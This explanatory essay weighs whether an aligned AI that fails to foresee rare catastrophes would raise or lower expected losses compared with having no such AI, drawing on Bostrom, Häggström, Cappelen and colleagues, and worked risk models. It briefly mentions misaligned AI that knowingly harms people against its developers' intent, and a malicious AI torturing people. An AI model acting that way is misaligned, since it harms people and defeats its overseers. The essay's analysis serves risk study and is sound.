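# Would an aligned AI that misses rare catastrophes leave the world worse off than having no such AI?

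## The objection and the comparison it calls for

An aligned AI tries to do what is good for people, or what they want. Much of the research on advanced AI is about how to build one, because a very capable system with other aims could do enormous harm. A smaller debate is about what could go wrong even if that research succeeds. An aligned AI can still get facts wrong, and it may overlook an engineered pandemic in preparation, a nuclear crisis about to escalate, or a side effect of a technology it recommended. These are rare catastrophes, events that have a low chance of happening in a given year but would kill a large share of humanity or all of it. Some people argue against building even an aligned AI because it will almost certainly miss one eventually. Others answer that people miss catastrophes too.

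### The argument and its missing premise

A version of the worry appears in Will Petillo's *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024), which summarizes, without endorsing, a theory called Substrate Needs Convergence. The theory starts from limits on what any system can know. Sensor readings are noisy and cover only a small part of the world, and models leave things out. So no agent, however intelligent, can work out every consequence of its actions, and the theory holds that errors grow as an AI's actions come to affect the whole world and feed back on one another. The theory then makes a far more contentious claim, that evolution-like selection among the AI's own parts will eventually override its original goals and destroy biological life. One can accept the opening steps without accepting this conclusion. A commenter on the post who rejected the theory still granted that "some small amount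 of error is nearly inevitable".

Reduced to those opening steps, the objection runs like this:

1. A powerful AI will act on a large scale, so its mistakes can be large too.
2. However capable it is, it will miss some rare catastrophes.
3. So nobody should build it, even if it is aligned.

The claim about misses has good support. Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that even a mind with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, if bound by the laws of physics, could reliably forecast chaotic systems only a short time ahead, because small uncertainties in them grow exponentially. *Position Paper: Bounded Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that general-purpose AI agents and their surroundings are too complex for anyone to anticipate every situation such an agent will meet.

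Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because it compares a world with the AI to a world without it, and the premises are about only the first. The same reasoning would count against national governments, which also act on a large scale and miss some catastrophes, yet very few people would abolish them for that reason without asking what would take their place. Human experts have also made large errors. In 1954 the designers of Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test on Bikini Atoll, expected a blast of 6 megatons, but it reached 15. As Nielsen (2026) recounts in *Which Future?*, the unexpected fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation and caused many deaths, though the exact number is disputed.

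The objection reaches its conclusion only if it also assumes that expected losses are higher if people build the AI than if they don't. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) include a comparison of this kind in their argument against safety measures in *AI Safety*. They assume that an AI will certainly fail at some point, and that the failure will be worse the more powerful the AI is by then. Their Comparison Premise adds that with safety measures in place, the first failure comes when the AI is more powerful than it would have been without them. Whether or not these assumptions are true, they imply that safety measures make the first failure worse. But both of the options they compare are worlds with AI, so their premise doesn't directly apply to the question of whether to build it at all.

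A world with the AI should be compared with the baseline, the world that would exist if nobody built that AI. The baseline has dangers too. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, denies that the choice is between "a risk-free baseline and a risky AI venture", and compares it to the choice facing a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient. Without it, the risk of dying on any given day is small, but the total risk grows over time. The baseline may also differ from the present, since somebody else may build a different AI.

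### Bad goals, honest mistakes and unpredictable machines

Discussions of what an AI might fail to foresee often turn into discussions of two related problems, the first of which is bad goals. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) separate misalignment, where an AI knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, from mistakes, where it causes harm without realising it. Their example of a mistake is an AI that runs a power grid and causes a blackout by overloading a transmission line it didn't know needed maintenance. They use "knowingly" very broadly, so a model that learned in training to sincerely believe that some harmful action is good still counts as misaligned.

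In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano draws the line in roughly the same place, though he is more lenient about errors of value. In his view, an assistant that buys apples because it thinks its user wants them is aligned even if the user wanted something else, because it was trying to do what the user wants. An aligned AI can therefore make moral and psychological errors as well as factual ones. Christiano concedes that a broader definition would be defensible, but he prefers the narrow one because the additional problems a broader one would cover seem to him much less urgent and likely to need different techniques.

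When an AI with good goals makes a mistaken prediction, its own action can do harm, as in the power-grid case, or it can fail to notice a danger that someone else, or nature, has started. The objection covers both, but Shah and colleagues define mistakes as outputs that directly cause harm, which includes the overloaded line but not the unnoticed asteroid.

Shah and colleagues expect severe harm from AI mistakes to be significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, because testing and other ordinary safety engineering should work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones. They give no figure for this judgement. They list four precautions (more capable AI, keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes, "shields" that verify its actions, and deployment in stages) but leave mistakes outside the scope of the paper. Their approach plans for systems at or above the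 level of the top one percent of skilled adults and leaves the novel risks of superintelligence for later work, but the objection is strongest for superintelligent AIs.

The other neighbouring problem is that we cannot predict what the AI will do. Peter Kuhn and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this the prediction problem in an essay on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism community. They argue that it is more basic than alignment, because nobody can establish that a system is aligned without some way of telling what kinds of outcome its behaviour tends to bring about. A common answer is that we can predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of a person playing the chess program Stockfish, who cannot predict its moves but can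 easily predict that it will win. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider the same answer using the Go program AlphaGo. They reply that it helps only someone who already knows the system's goal, and that finding out a goal acquired in training already requires predicting the system's behaviour.

That dispute is about what people can know about the AI, whereas the objection is about what the AI can know about the world. An AI could be an excellent forecaster even if its makers don't understand it, and a poor one even if they do.

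### The same sum for both worlds

A comparison needs the same calculation on each side. A simple one is

**expected yearly loss = threat rate × miss rate × damage**

The threat rate is the number of potential catastrophes that arise each year. The miss rate is the share of those threats that nobody foresees and stops, and damage is the average harm from each missed threat. We estimate all three for the baseline and for the world with the AI. For the world with the AI, we also include a transition risk, which is the one-off chance that building and launching the AI causes a catastrophe. This includes the chance that its builders wrongly believe it is aligned.

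The formula is a simplification made for this comparison and isn't based on any published model of AI risk, but it resembles formulas used for other risk estimates. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg express the probability that a given risk causes extinction as the product of three probabilities: that it gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, that the catastrophe then becomes global, and that the global catastrophe then kills everyone. Analysts of terrorism have long used "threat × vulnerability × consequence". The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) describes vulnerability in this formula as the conditional probability that protective systems fail, which closely resembles the miss rate.

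Foresight, the ability to see a danger early and clearly enough to act on it, affects the comparison through the miss rate. The comparison depends on the AI's relative predictive power, meaning how well it foresees dangers compared with the people and institutions that would otherwise do so. The ratio of their miss rates measures this only roughly, because a threat that somebody foresees but nobody stops also counts as a miss.

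Background risk is the yearly chance of catastrophe that persists for as long as the world stays as it is. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, which credits Bostrom with the distinction between background and transition risk, gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to hit by 2030 than by 2029 because there is one more year in which it can. Transition risk comes from making a particular change, and waiting does not automatically raise or lower it. The worlds with and without the AI both have background risk, but only the world with the AI has the transition risk of launching it.

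The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Suppose every missed threat is fatal to humanity, so the damage is equal in the two worlds. Without the AI, 0.02 threats arise per year, or one every fifty years, and people miss 10% of them. The yearly risk is therefore 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, or 0.2%. With the AI, threats are just as frequent but only 2% get through, so the yearly risk falls to 0.04%.

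| World | Threats a year | Miss rate | Yearly risk | Risk over a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the AI | 0.02 | 10% | 0.2% | 18% |
| With the AI, same threats | 0.02 | 2% | 0.04% | 4% |
| With the AI, five times the threats | 0.10 | 2% | 0.2% | 18% |
| With the AI, ten times the threats | 0.20 | 2% | 0.4% | 33% |

The miss rate with the AI is a fifth of the baseline rate, so a fivefold rise in threats cancels the gain, and a tenfold rise makes the world with the AI twice as risky each year as the baseline. If damage is equal, the break-even rise in threats is the baseline miss rate divided by the miss rate with the AI. Mistakes like the power-grid one also raise the threat rate, however good the AI is at spotting dangers that others create, because its own actions start new ones.

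The table leaves out the risk of the launch itself, or transition risk. If threats stay the same, the chance of surviving a century without the AI is e^(−0.2), about 82%. With the AI, it is e^(−0.04), about 96%, multiplied by the chance of surviving the launch. The two are equal at a transition risk of 1 − e^(−0.16), or about 15%. Below that figure, the lower yearly risk outweighs the danger of the launch within a hundred years.

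The 15% is sensitive to assumptions that have little to do with the AI, such as the length of the period considered. Over ten years, the same yearly reduction in risk would offset a transition risk of only 1.6%, and over five hundred years, 55%. If the AI also tripled the threats, the century figure would drop to about 8%. The result also depends on how outcomes are measured. Bostrom uses a similar model, with one yearly hazard before the launch, another after it, and a one-off risk in between, but he considers the expected length of people's lives and sets no cut-off date. When life is equally good before and after, his condition is that the launch risk must be below 1 minus the ratio of the later hazard to the earlier one. His hazards are individual people's chances of dying from any cause, so only the form of the condition carries over. With yearly hazards of 0.2% before the launch and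 0.04% after it, the condition gives an acceptable launch risk of up to 80%. The yearly risks are the same as in the 15% calculation, but the result differs because Bostrom's condition is based on the average length of survival rather than the chance of surviving the century.

Holding damage equal is the most doubtful step in the example. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argues that formulas of this type can misdirect government spending on protection, and the National Research Council warns against simple multiplication when the terms depend on one another. The formula here avoids that problem within a single world, because it averages damage over the missed threats only. The error comes from changing one term and assuming that the others stay the same. Suppose people miss ten out of every hundred threats, and nine of those ten would each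 kill a tenth of humanity while the last would kill everyone. An AI that catches the nine but misses the last one cuts the miss rate by a factor of ten but the expected loss by a little less than half.

### What the disagreement is about

Those who think that foresight only has to be better than ours object to quoting a miss rate for the AI but not for the baseline. If power creates dangers faster than foresight removes them, it is a mistake to treat the threat rate, and perhaps the damage, as constant. In one of the scenarios in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), for instance, the chance of extinction at any moment rises with the logarithm of consumption, so faster growth brings more danger. People who hold that any risk of ruin is too much object to the way damage enters the calculation. They deny that a lower yearly risk later on can make up for a risk of ruin during the transition, because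 ruin is a loss from which there is no recovery. And if the two worlds cannot be compared, the term in dispute is the baseline itself, because nobody can then say whether its expected loss is larger than the AI world's.

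## The view that foresight only has to be better than ours

People who hold this view accept that an aligned AI will miss some catastrophes, but they count a miss against it only if people would have caught the catastrophe without it. A disaster that neither the AI nor anyone else could foresee is a danger with or without the AI, so it doesn't affect the comparison unless the AI makes it more likely.

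If people keep looking out for dangers themselves, the AI's foresight may not have to be better than theirs. Suppose people miss 10% of threats and the AI alone would miss 30%. If they miss threats independently of each other, only 3% get past both. The gain shrinks the more they miss the same threats, and it disappears if the AI misses everything that people miss. If people stop looking and rely on the AI, the miss rate rises to 30%. So "better than ours" is the right test for an AI that replaces human foresight. An AI that adds to human foresight only has to catch some of the threats people miss, provided that somebody acts on its warnings and that false alarms don't do too much harm.

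### Protection against other dangers

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a well-designed superintelligence would lower other existential risks, meaning dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) expects a superintelligence to be better than humans at working out which policies would lead to which results. That can be true even if the superintelligence is sometimes wrong. He then considers the order in which dangerous technologies arrive, using the example of advanced nanotechnology, which people might use in war or terrorism. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive it unaided and then survive the arrival of superintelligence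 as well. A superintelligence that arrived first could help humanity survive nanotechnology. He concludes that humanity would minimize the overall risk by building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

The argument depends on an asymmetry between superintelligence and nanotechnology. In a 2002 passage reproduced in the EA Forum post *Differential technological development*, Bostrom says that a superintelligence would shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive nanomachines and adequate defences against them, but that having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

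In an invented example, launching a superintelligence carries a 20% risk of extinction, and nanotechnology carries a 10% risk, which a superintelligence would cut to 1%. Because of this asymmetry, humanity's chance of surviving both is 79% (0.80 × 0.99) if superintelligence comes first and 72% (0.90 × 0.80) if nanotechnology does. But the 72% figure holds only if AI safety researchers make no progress in the meantime. If they use the extra years to cut the launch risk by more than eight percentage points, to below 12%, it becomes safer for nanotechnology to come first.

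Bostrom's argument about order also assumes that superintelligence will probably arrive at some point. *Superintelligence* states a general version of this assumption, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. As quoted in *Differential technological development*, the conjecture is that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease. Bostrom thinks trying to steer technology can still be worthwhile, because it matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what context. His argument therefore gives more support to building superintelligence before certain other inventions than to building it at all. Someone who thinks a lasting ban is possible can accept what he says about the order and still prefer the ban.

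### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom's 2026 paper starts with a model in which humanity either launches a superintelligence now or never does, so the model doesn't assume that superintelligence is coming anyway. He answers people who liken AI development to Russian roulette by comparing it to heart surgery instead. A patient who declines a bypass still has heart disease, whereas someone who declines to play Russian roulette is unharmed. Similarly, he points out that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and he expects existential risk from sources other than AI to grow as other powerful technologies appear. An aligned superintelligence could cure diseases, advise on the likely consequences of world-scale decisions, help countries avoid war and counter new biological weapons.

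On this analogy, refusing to build an aligned AI because it will one day miss a catastrophe is like refusing heart bypass surgery because one will eventually die of something else. The later death matters because it limits how many years the surgery can add, but it isn't a reason to refuse without first estimating that number.

The analogy is weaker on two other points. A surgeon can usually tell the patient how many people have died in similar operations, but nobody has ever launched a superintelligence. The patient also decides only for himself, whereas launching a superintelligence would put everyone else at risk too.

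The model itself needs very little mathematics. Global life expectancy is about 73 years and the median person is a little over 30, so Bostrom puts average remaining life without superintelligence at 40 years. With superintelligence, he assumes that rejuvenation medicine would hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, which is about 0.07%. At that constant rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching carries a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

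(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which means that *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The general version uses the yearly chance of dying before the launch, m0, and after a successful one, m1. Someone who faces a constant yearly chance m of dying can expect to live another 1/m years. Each year also gets a weight for quality of life, q0 before the launch and q1 after it. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × q1/m1 is greater than q0/m0, and rearranging this gives

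***x* < 1 − q0·m1/(q1·m0)**

If life after the launch were twice as good as life now, the threshold would rise from 97% to nearly 99%.

Bostrom calls the 1,400 years conservative, since a superintelligence could also reduce deaths from accidents and infections. But the threshold is as high as 97% mainly because he assumes a cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40 that people can now expect, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or one third. That is still a far greater risk than most people would accept for a new technology.

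Other assumptions matter about as much. The simple model values a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year. In later versions Bostrom discounts the future, with 3% a year as his middle setting. Adding that rate to both m0 and m1 in the simple model lowers the threshold from 97% to 44%. He also allows for people valuing extra years less the more of them they already expect. He observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them on the spot. In the simple model without discounting, the degree of risk aversion he takes from health economics research lowers the threshold only to about 93%.

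### Adding missed catastrophes to the model

None of these versions has a separate term for catastrophes that a successfully launched AI fails to foresee. The 0.07% is the current death rate of young adults, which includes no deaths from a global catastrophe. The extension that follows is a calculation for this comparison and is not in Bostrom's paper.

Let *h* be the yearly chance, after a successful launch, that a missed catastrophe kills everyone. The yearly chance of dying is then 1/1,400 + *h*, so if quality of life stays the same, the threshold becomes

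***x* < 1 − 40 × (1/1,400 + *h*)**

| Yearly chance that a missed catastrophe kills everyone | Average remaining life after a successful launch | Launch risk below which lives get longer | Threshold with future years discounted at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,400 years | 97% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 583 years | 93% | 42% |
| 1% | 93 years | 57% | 26% |
| 2.43% | 40 years | 0% | 0% |

A 1% yearly chance of extinction gives humanity a 63% chance of dying out within a century, and makes extinction practically certain over a long enough period. Even so, launching an AI with this yearly risk would lengthen the average life of people now living as long as the launch risk was below 57%. So even if the AI is bound to miss a fatal catastrophe eventually, people alive today could still be better off with it, depending on how soon the miss is likely to come.

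The table also somewhat understates the case for the AI, because it includes no risk of global catastrophe in the baseline. Suppose that without the AI there is a 0.2% yearly chance that everyone dies, as in the previous section's worked example. Average remaining life in the baseline then falls from 40 years to 37, and the 57% threshold rises to 60%. The yearly risk of extinction is five times higher with the AI than in this baseline, but launching still makes the average life longer. So on Bostrom's assumptions about medicine, the world with the AI doesn't have to be safer from catastrophe, because the years gained from curing ageing can outweigh those lost to disasters.

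The very high thresholds for acceptable launch risk apply only if the AI cures ageing. Suppose instead that it leaves ordinary mortality as it is and only cuts the yearly risk of extinction from 0.2% to 0.04%. Average remaining life then rises from 37.0 years to 39.4, and the launch is worth it only if its risk is below about 6%. If the AI leaves the risk of extinction unchanged too, no launch risk is worth taking. The argument for building the AI as a protection against catastrophe therefore depends on both a large improvement in foresight and a fairly safe launch.

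Medical progress could weaken that argument. *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that biomedical research can continue without superintelligence, with help from narrowly focused AI. Suppose this research raised average remaining life in the baseline from 40 years to 100. With no missed catastrophes, the threshold would fall only from 97% to 93%. But with a 1% yearly chance of a fatal miss, people could expect only 93 years after a successful launch, so even a perfectly safe launch would shorten their lives. Bostrom agrees that effective anti-ageing treatments would strengthen the case for waiting, but he doubts that breakthroughs short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly. The website's main objection is that superintelligence would kill the people it is supposed to save, which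 amounts to putting the launch risk above every threshold in the table.

### Whose lives count

All these thresholds concern the lifespans of people who are alive now. Bostrom explicitly takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of existing people. He leaves for later work the impersonal view, which also counts the lives of possible future people.

The two views can lead to opposite judgments of the same AI. If the launch goes well and the yearly chance of extinction is then 1%, compared with 0.2% without the AI, existing people can expect 93 more years with the AI and 37 without it. But humanity's chance of surviving the century is 37% with the AI and 82% without it. The AI is therefore good for people alive today but probably terrible for everybody who might come after them.

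In *Full speed ahead!*, a response to Bostrom's 2026 paper, the mathematician Olle Häggström mainly objects that the paper counts only existing people. He finds this especially odd because Bostrom's earlier work helped make the welfare of far-future generations a central concern of research on existential risk. Häggström also objects that the paper measures well-being and mostly ignores what people want. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for one another. He reasons that old people who care about their grandchildren would prefer a later launch and young people who care about their grandparents an earlier one, so the two roughly cancel out. Häggström replies that this covers only concern for people already alive and leaves out his own concern for future generations.

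Bostrom has not published a reply to Häggström, but he has answered similar complaints from readers online. He thinks the person-affecting view could be part of a more complicated ethical position, so its implications are worth working out, as his earlier papers did for the impersonal view. He does not claim that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He also argues that governments behave more as if they were trying to benefit their present citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live.

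That last point is probably true, but it doesn't justify giving future people no weight at all, and even a moderate weight changes the answer. Suppose people alive today value the continued existence of humanity after them as much as *V* extra years of life for each of them, and, for simplicity, that humanity is safe unless the launch kills it. The condition becomes (1 − *x*) × (1,400 + *V*) > 40 + *V*. The threshold is 97% when *V* is zero, 49% when *V* is 1,400 years, and 9% when *V* is 14,000 years. So people who care about future generations roughly as much as about their own very long lives would reject a 97% risk, even if they aren't impartial guardians of all those generations.

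Another objection builds on a footnote in which Bostrom says that the launch risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The model therefore treats a 97% chance that everybody dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people. If the remaining 3% each lived for 1,400 years, the average across everyone would be 42 years, which is more than 40. By the model's standard, killing 97 of every 100 people to give the other three very long lives would therefore be worthwhile, a conclusion almost everybody would find monstrous. Critics add that the gamble is, if anything, worse than the massacre, because the massacre leaves survivors who could have children and rebuild.

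Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only when launching raises life expectancy, and that he never meant it to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. It ignores how the extra years are distributed, for example, and some of his later models try to correct for such omissions. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing a technology to go ahead, even if the expected numbers are the same. A lottery that gives some people 1,400 years and others nothing is also very unequal, which some people think is bad in itself. These are good reasons to reject the massacre without rejecting the gamble. They don't address the point about survivors, which again concerns future generations.

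For people alive today, a yearly chance of 0.1% that a missed catastrophe kills everyone adds as much to the risk of dying as a yearly chance of 1% that one kills a tenth of humanity. The model considers only these people, so it gives no reason to prefer an AI that is especially good at foreseeing extinction. On the impersonal view, that skill could be the most important thing about the AI.

Häggström raises one objection that doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. He thinks nobody should take such a risk on humanity's behalf without consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population, though he grants that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. He notes that the paper never mentions consent. The surgery analogy makes this omission more noticeable, since a surgeon who is sure that an operation would help still has to ask the patient. But people's consent to a launch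 doesn't determine whether it would make them safer. A majority could refuse an AI that would have lengthened their lives, as patients sometimes refuse operations that would have saved them.

Häggström also suspects that the paper's disclaimers let Bostrom argue for haste while denying that he recommends it. Bostrom does write that his analysis supports no particular policy on its own, but he soon condenses it into the advice "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning move quickly towards very capable AI and then be ready to pause before deploying it fully. Readers could easily remember the advice and forget the disclaimer, so the suspicion has some basis. It affects how people should use the paper but not the paper's calculations.

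People who reject the person-affecting view can still judge the AI against the alternative and agree that its foresight only has to be better than ours. Bostrom's argument about nanotechnology compares humanity's chances of survival in two possible futures, and future generations benefit from that survival too. But on the impersonal view, a cure for ageing matters far less than the risk of extinction, so the quality of the AI's foresight matters much more. People who care about future generations will therefore demand a much safer launch than Bostrom's model requires, and for them a cure for ageing would not make up for foresight that turned out to be worse than ours.

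### A small real case: driverless cars

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has made this kind of comparison using crash records. It reports that its cars have far fewer crashes that injure someone than human drivers do.

The cars also make mistakes that few human drivers would make, for instance at road works or on streets that emergency crews have closed.

A regulator could keep self-driving cars off the kinds of road where they handle unusual situations badly and let them carry passengers elsewhere. Requiring perfection would keep them off every road, while looking only at their average safety might let them drive anywhere. The regulator would still be comparing the cars with human drivers, but in more detail, because an AI can be much safer than people on average and worse than they are in a particular kind of rare situation. An average over millions of ordinary miles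 is a poor measure of how an AI handles such situations, which matter most when the AI is supposed to foresee catastrophes.

Crashes are also common enough to count. Human drivers have many injury crashes per 100 million miles, so a large difference is easy to detect. A difference in deaths is harder to detect because the American rate is only a little over one per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive well over 200 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was safer. Showing with the same confidence that the yearly risk of extinction was below 0.2% would take about 1,500 years without an extinction. We therefore can't compare a world with the AI to one without it by counting catastrophes, though forecasting scores on more ordinary events provide some indirect evidence.

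People can accept an imperfect self-driving car partly because society survives every crash. Engineers can study what went wrong, and regulators can take the cars off the road until someone fixes the fault. If an AI missed a catastrophe that killed everyone, nobody would be left to correct the AI.

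## The view that power creates dangers faster than foresight removes them

Driverless cars are fairly simple to compare with human drivers because both meet the same traffic, but a powerful AI could change the dangers people face. Even if it foresaw far more than people do now, the world might become riskier because failures were larger, the AI attempted harder things, or it helped people discover new weapons.

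### The doomed climber

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen and colleagues begin with a rock climber who is certain to fall. She asks for chalk when she is four feet above the ground. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so she might die instead of breaking a few bones. It would therefore be wrong to give it to her.

They argue that safety measures for AI can work like the chalk. Their argument has four premises:

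1. Certain failure: a safety failure will occur.
2. Getting worse: the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. Comparison: we expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. Common decency: if we expect things to go worse if we do something than if we don't, we shouldn't do it.

They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. If all four premises are true, nobody should provide safety measures for AI. They present this as a puzzle and ask anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant to say which premise is false. They don't object to sterilizing surgical instruments or locking the front door, because neither makes scalpels or burglars more dangerous over time.

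Foresight could be this kind of safety measure. Suppose an AI foresees and prevents nearly all of its own accidents. After years without trouble, people let it run power grids, hospitals and armies. The first accident it fails to foresee then does far more harm than an early accident would have. To make this an argument against building the AI at all, we have to treat civilization as the climber and the AI as the chalk. The AI prevents the smaller disasters that would have slowed civilization down, so the first disaster it misses happens when technology is more powerful.

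### Optimism, mitigation and holism

Cappelen and colleagues sort the possible replies into three groups. Optimists deny that failure is certain. They have to claim that safety can improve faster than danger grows. Saying that safety measures will make disasters rarer isn't enough, because rarer disasters come later and, on the getting-worse premise, are larger.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt this for three reasons. The first, which they call bottlenecking, is that every safety measure depends on something fallible, such as a regulator, a programmer or a switch that cuts the power. The second, the perfection barrier, is that it is difficult to get from very good safety to near-perfect safety, while causing damage doesn't require such precision. They compare this to darts, where a bullseye covering a tenth of the board can be more than ten times as hard to hit as the board itself. The third,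 equilibrium fluctuation, challenges the hope that AI will protect people from the dangers it creates. Even if an AI's ability to protect people kept pace with its ability to harm them, the balance would vary from moment to moment, and a brief lapse could be disastrous.

Mitigators accept that AI will fail but try to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues reply that mitigation faces the same obstacles, and that it may also widen the range of dates on which a failure could happen. Suppose the damage from a failure starts at 1 unit and doubles every five years. A failure in year ten causes 4 units of damage. If the failure is equally likely to come in year five or year fifteen, the average date is still year ten, but the expected damage is 5 units.

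They concede that some measures both prevent failures and soften them. Handles fixed to the rock would make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab on the way down. Foresight may be more like the handles than the chalk. An AI that missed the start of an epidemic could still predict where the disease would spread next, and people could use that prediction to limit deaths.

Holists think the first failure is the wrong thing to measure. Cappelen and colleagues give a good example in the holists' favour. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the terrorist's first successful attack fifteen times deadlier, but you should obviously still save it. Cappelen and colleagues accept this but reply that we are less certain about AI. Perhaps the destruction of the village would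 lead the town to improve its defences. They also find it implausible that anyone could be sure an AI Armageddon will happen whatever people do. That is consistent with their certain-failure premise, which concerns only a disaster that kills 10,000 people. But they still need to show that preventing an early disaster makes the later ones worse overall.

### When the first failure is not the last

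A small model with invented numbers makes the holists' point more precise. Suppose a failure today would kill 10,000 people, and that toll grows by 5% a year. An AI with mediocre foresight fails once every five years on average, and one with better foresight fails once every ten. If *r* is the average number of failures per year and *g* is the yearly growth rate of the toll, the first failure kills an average of 10,000 × *r*/(*r* − *g*) people, as long as *r* is larger than *g*. Expected deaths over *T* years are 10,000 × *r* × (e^(*gT*) − 1)/*g*.

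| | One failure every 5 years | One failure every 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Average deaths in the first failure | 13,000 | 20,000 |
| Expected deaths over 20 years, if AI stays in use | 69,000 | 34,000 |
| Lives saved before the first failure, at 5,000 a year | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| Lives saved minus deaths, if the first failure ends the use of AI | 12,000 | 30,000 |

Better foresight makes the first failure about 50% deadlier, as Cappelen and colleagues would predict. It also halves total deaths over twenty years, because the AI fails half as often at every level of power. So if people keep using AI after it fails, the size of the first failure is a poor guide to the total harm.

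The climb argument is stronger if no further failures follow the first. That could happen if an early accident frightens people into stopping, and it might then be better for the accident to happen while AI is still weak. In a footnote, Cappelen and colleagues consider the opposite possibility, that a mild failure would change nothing and only a serious one would end the climb for good. They call this somewhat naive but admit they have no decisive argument against it. Whether foresight helps therefore depends partly on how large a disaster it would take to make people stop, which nobody knows.

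Even if the first failure ends the use of AI, the argument leaves out what the AI prevented before then. In the table's last row, the AI with better foresight does better because it has five more years to save lives. With these numbers, that holds whenever AI prevents more than about 1,300 deaths a year.

Cappelen and colleagues call this reply net-positive-impact holism and mention illnesses and nuclear disasters that AI might save us from. They answer that every potential long-term benefit has a competing potential harm, since an AI that could cure cancer could also create a horrific virus. But the two need not be equally likely, because an aligned AI will try to cure cancer and will create the virus only by mistake. They also accept that the benefits of air travel clearly outweigh the occasional crash, so they agree in principle that prevented harms and other benefits count, but they doubt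 that any benefit could make up for Armageddon.

Their argument is strongest when the risk is extinction. If an early failure would kill 10,000 people and end AI development for good, while a late one would kill all eight billion, the late failure is 800,000 times as deadly. If only deaths count, safety measures would have to cut the chance of failure to less than one in 800,000 to be worth having, and few safety measures of any kind are that reliable.

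If the early failure doesn't end AI development, however, AI becomes powerful enough to kill everyone with or without the safety measures, and the measures at least delay the disaster. Cappelen and colleagues note that once the climber is high enough for a fall to be fatal, climbing higher doesn't make the fall worse. They think the harm from AI may have no such limit, because AI could do worse than kill everyone, for example by torturing people forever. An AI with malicious goals might do that, but it is hard to see how an aligned AI could do it through a failure of foresight.

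### Is failure certain?

Cappelen and colleagues' argument depends heavily on the premise that failure is certain. If a safety measure instead had an even chance of preventing failure forever, it would do harm only if the later failure were more than twice as bad as the earlier one. One reader on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI risk, asked whether the paper simply assumed its conclusion. It doesn't quite do that, since certain failure gives no reason to reject safety measures without the paper's other premises.

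Another reader objected that the safety measure many people want is a pause in AI development, which is more like talking the climber down than giving her chalk. The objection seems right, because a pause keeps AI from becoming more powerful, so the comparison premise is false for it. But other developers may continue. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) rejects a proposal to limit AI to its 2010 level, arguing that many developers would probably build better systems anyway because of their benefits.

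Failure becomes practically certain if the yearly risk never falls below some fixed level and people wait long enough. A risk of 0.1% a year adds up to 63% over a thousand years and more than 99.99% over ten thousand. But the same is true of a world without AI. In a reply to critics of a later paper, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne count failures over thousands of years, a period in which nation-states could also cause extinction-level catastrophes. Over periods that long, the certainty of failure is no reason to prefer a world without AI. The comparison depends on when the failures would come and how bad they would be.

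Failure also does not have to become certain if the risk keeps falling. Suppose the yearly risk is 1% in the first decade and halves every ten years after that. The chance of failure over all future time is then only about 18%. Optimists need something like this to be true, and an AI that got better at foreseeing disasters as it became more powerful might make it true.

Whether the risk can fall that far depends partly on how likely safety measures are to fail together. Three layers of protection that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together only once in a thousand cases if their failures were independent, but could do so as often as once in ten if they share a weakness. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* considers seven weaknesses that different techniques could have in common. One is that a technique may work only up to a certain level of capability, or may stop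 working if AI improves very suddenly. Unlike a technique that keeps working as AI becomes more powerful, one with this weakness closely resembles the chalk, because it lets people build more powerful systems and then fails.

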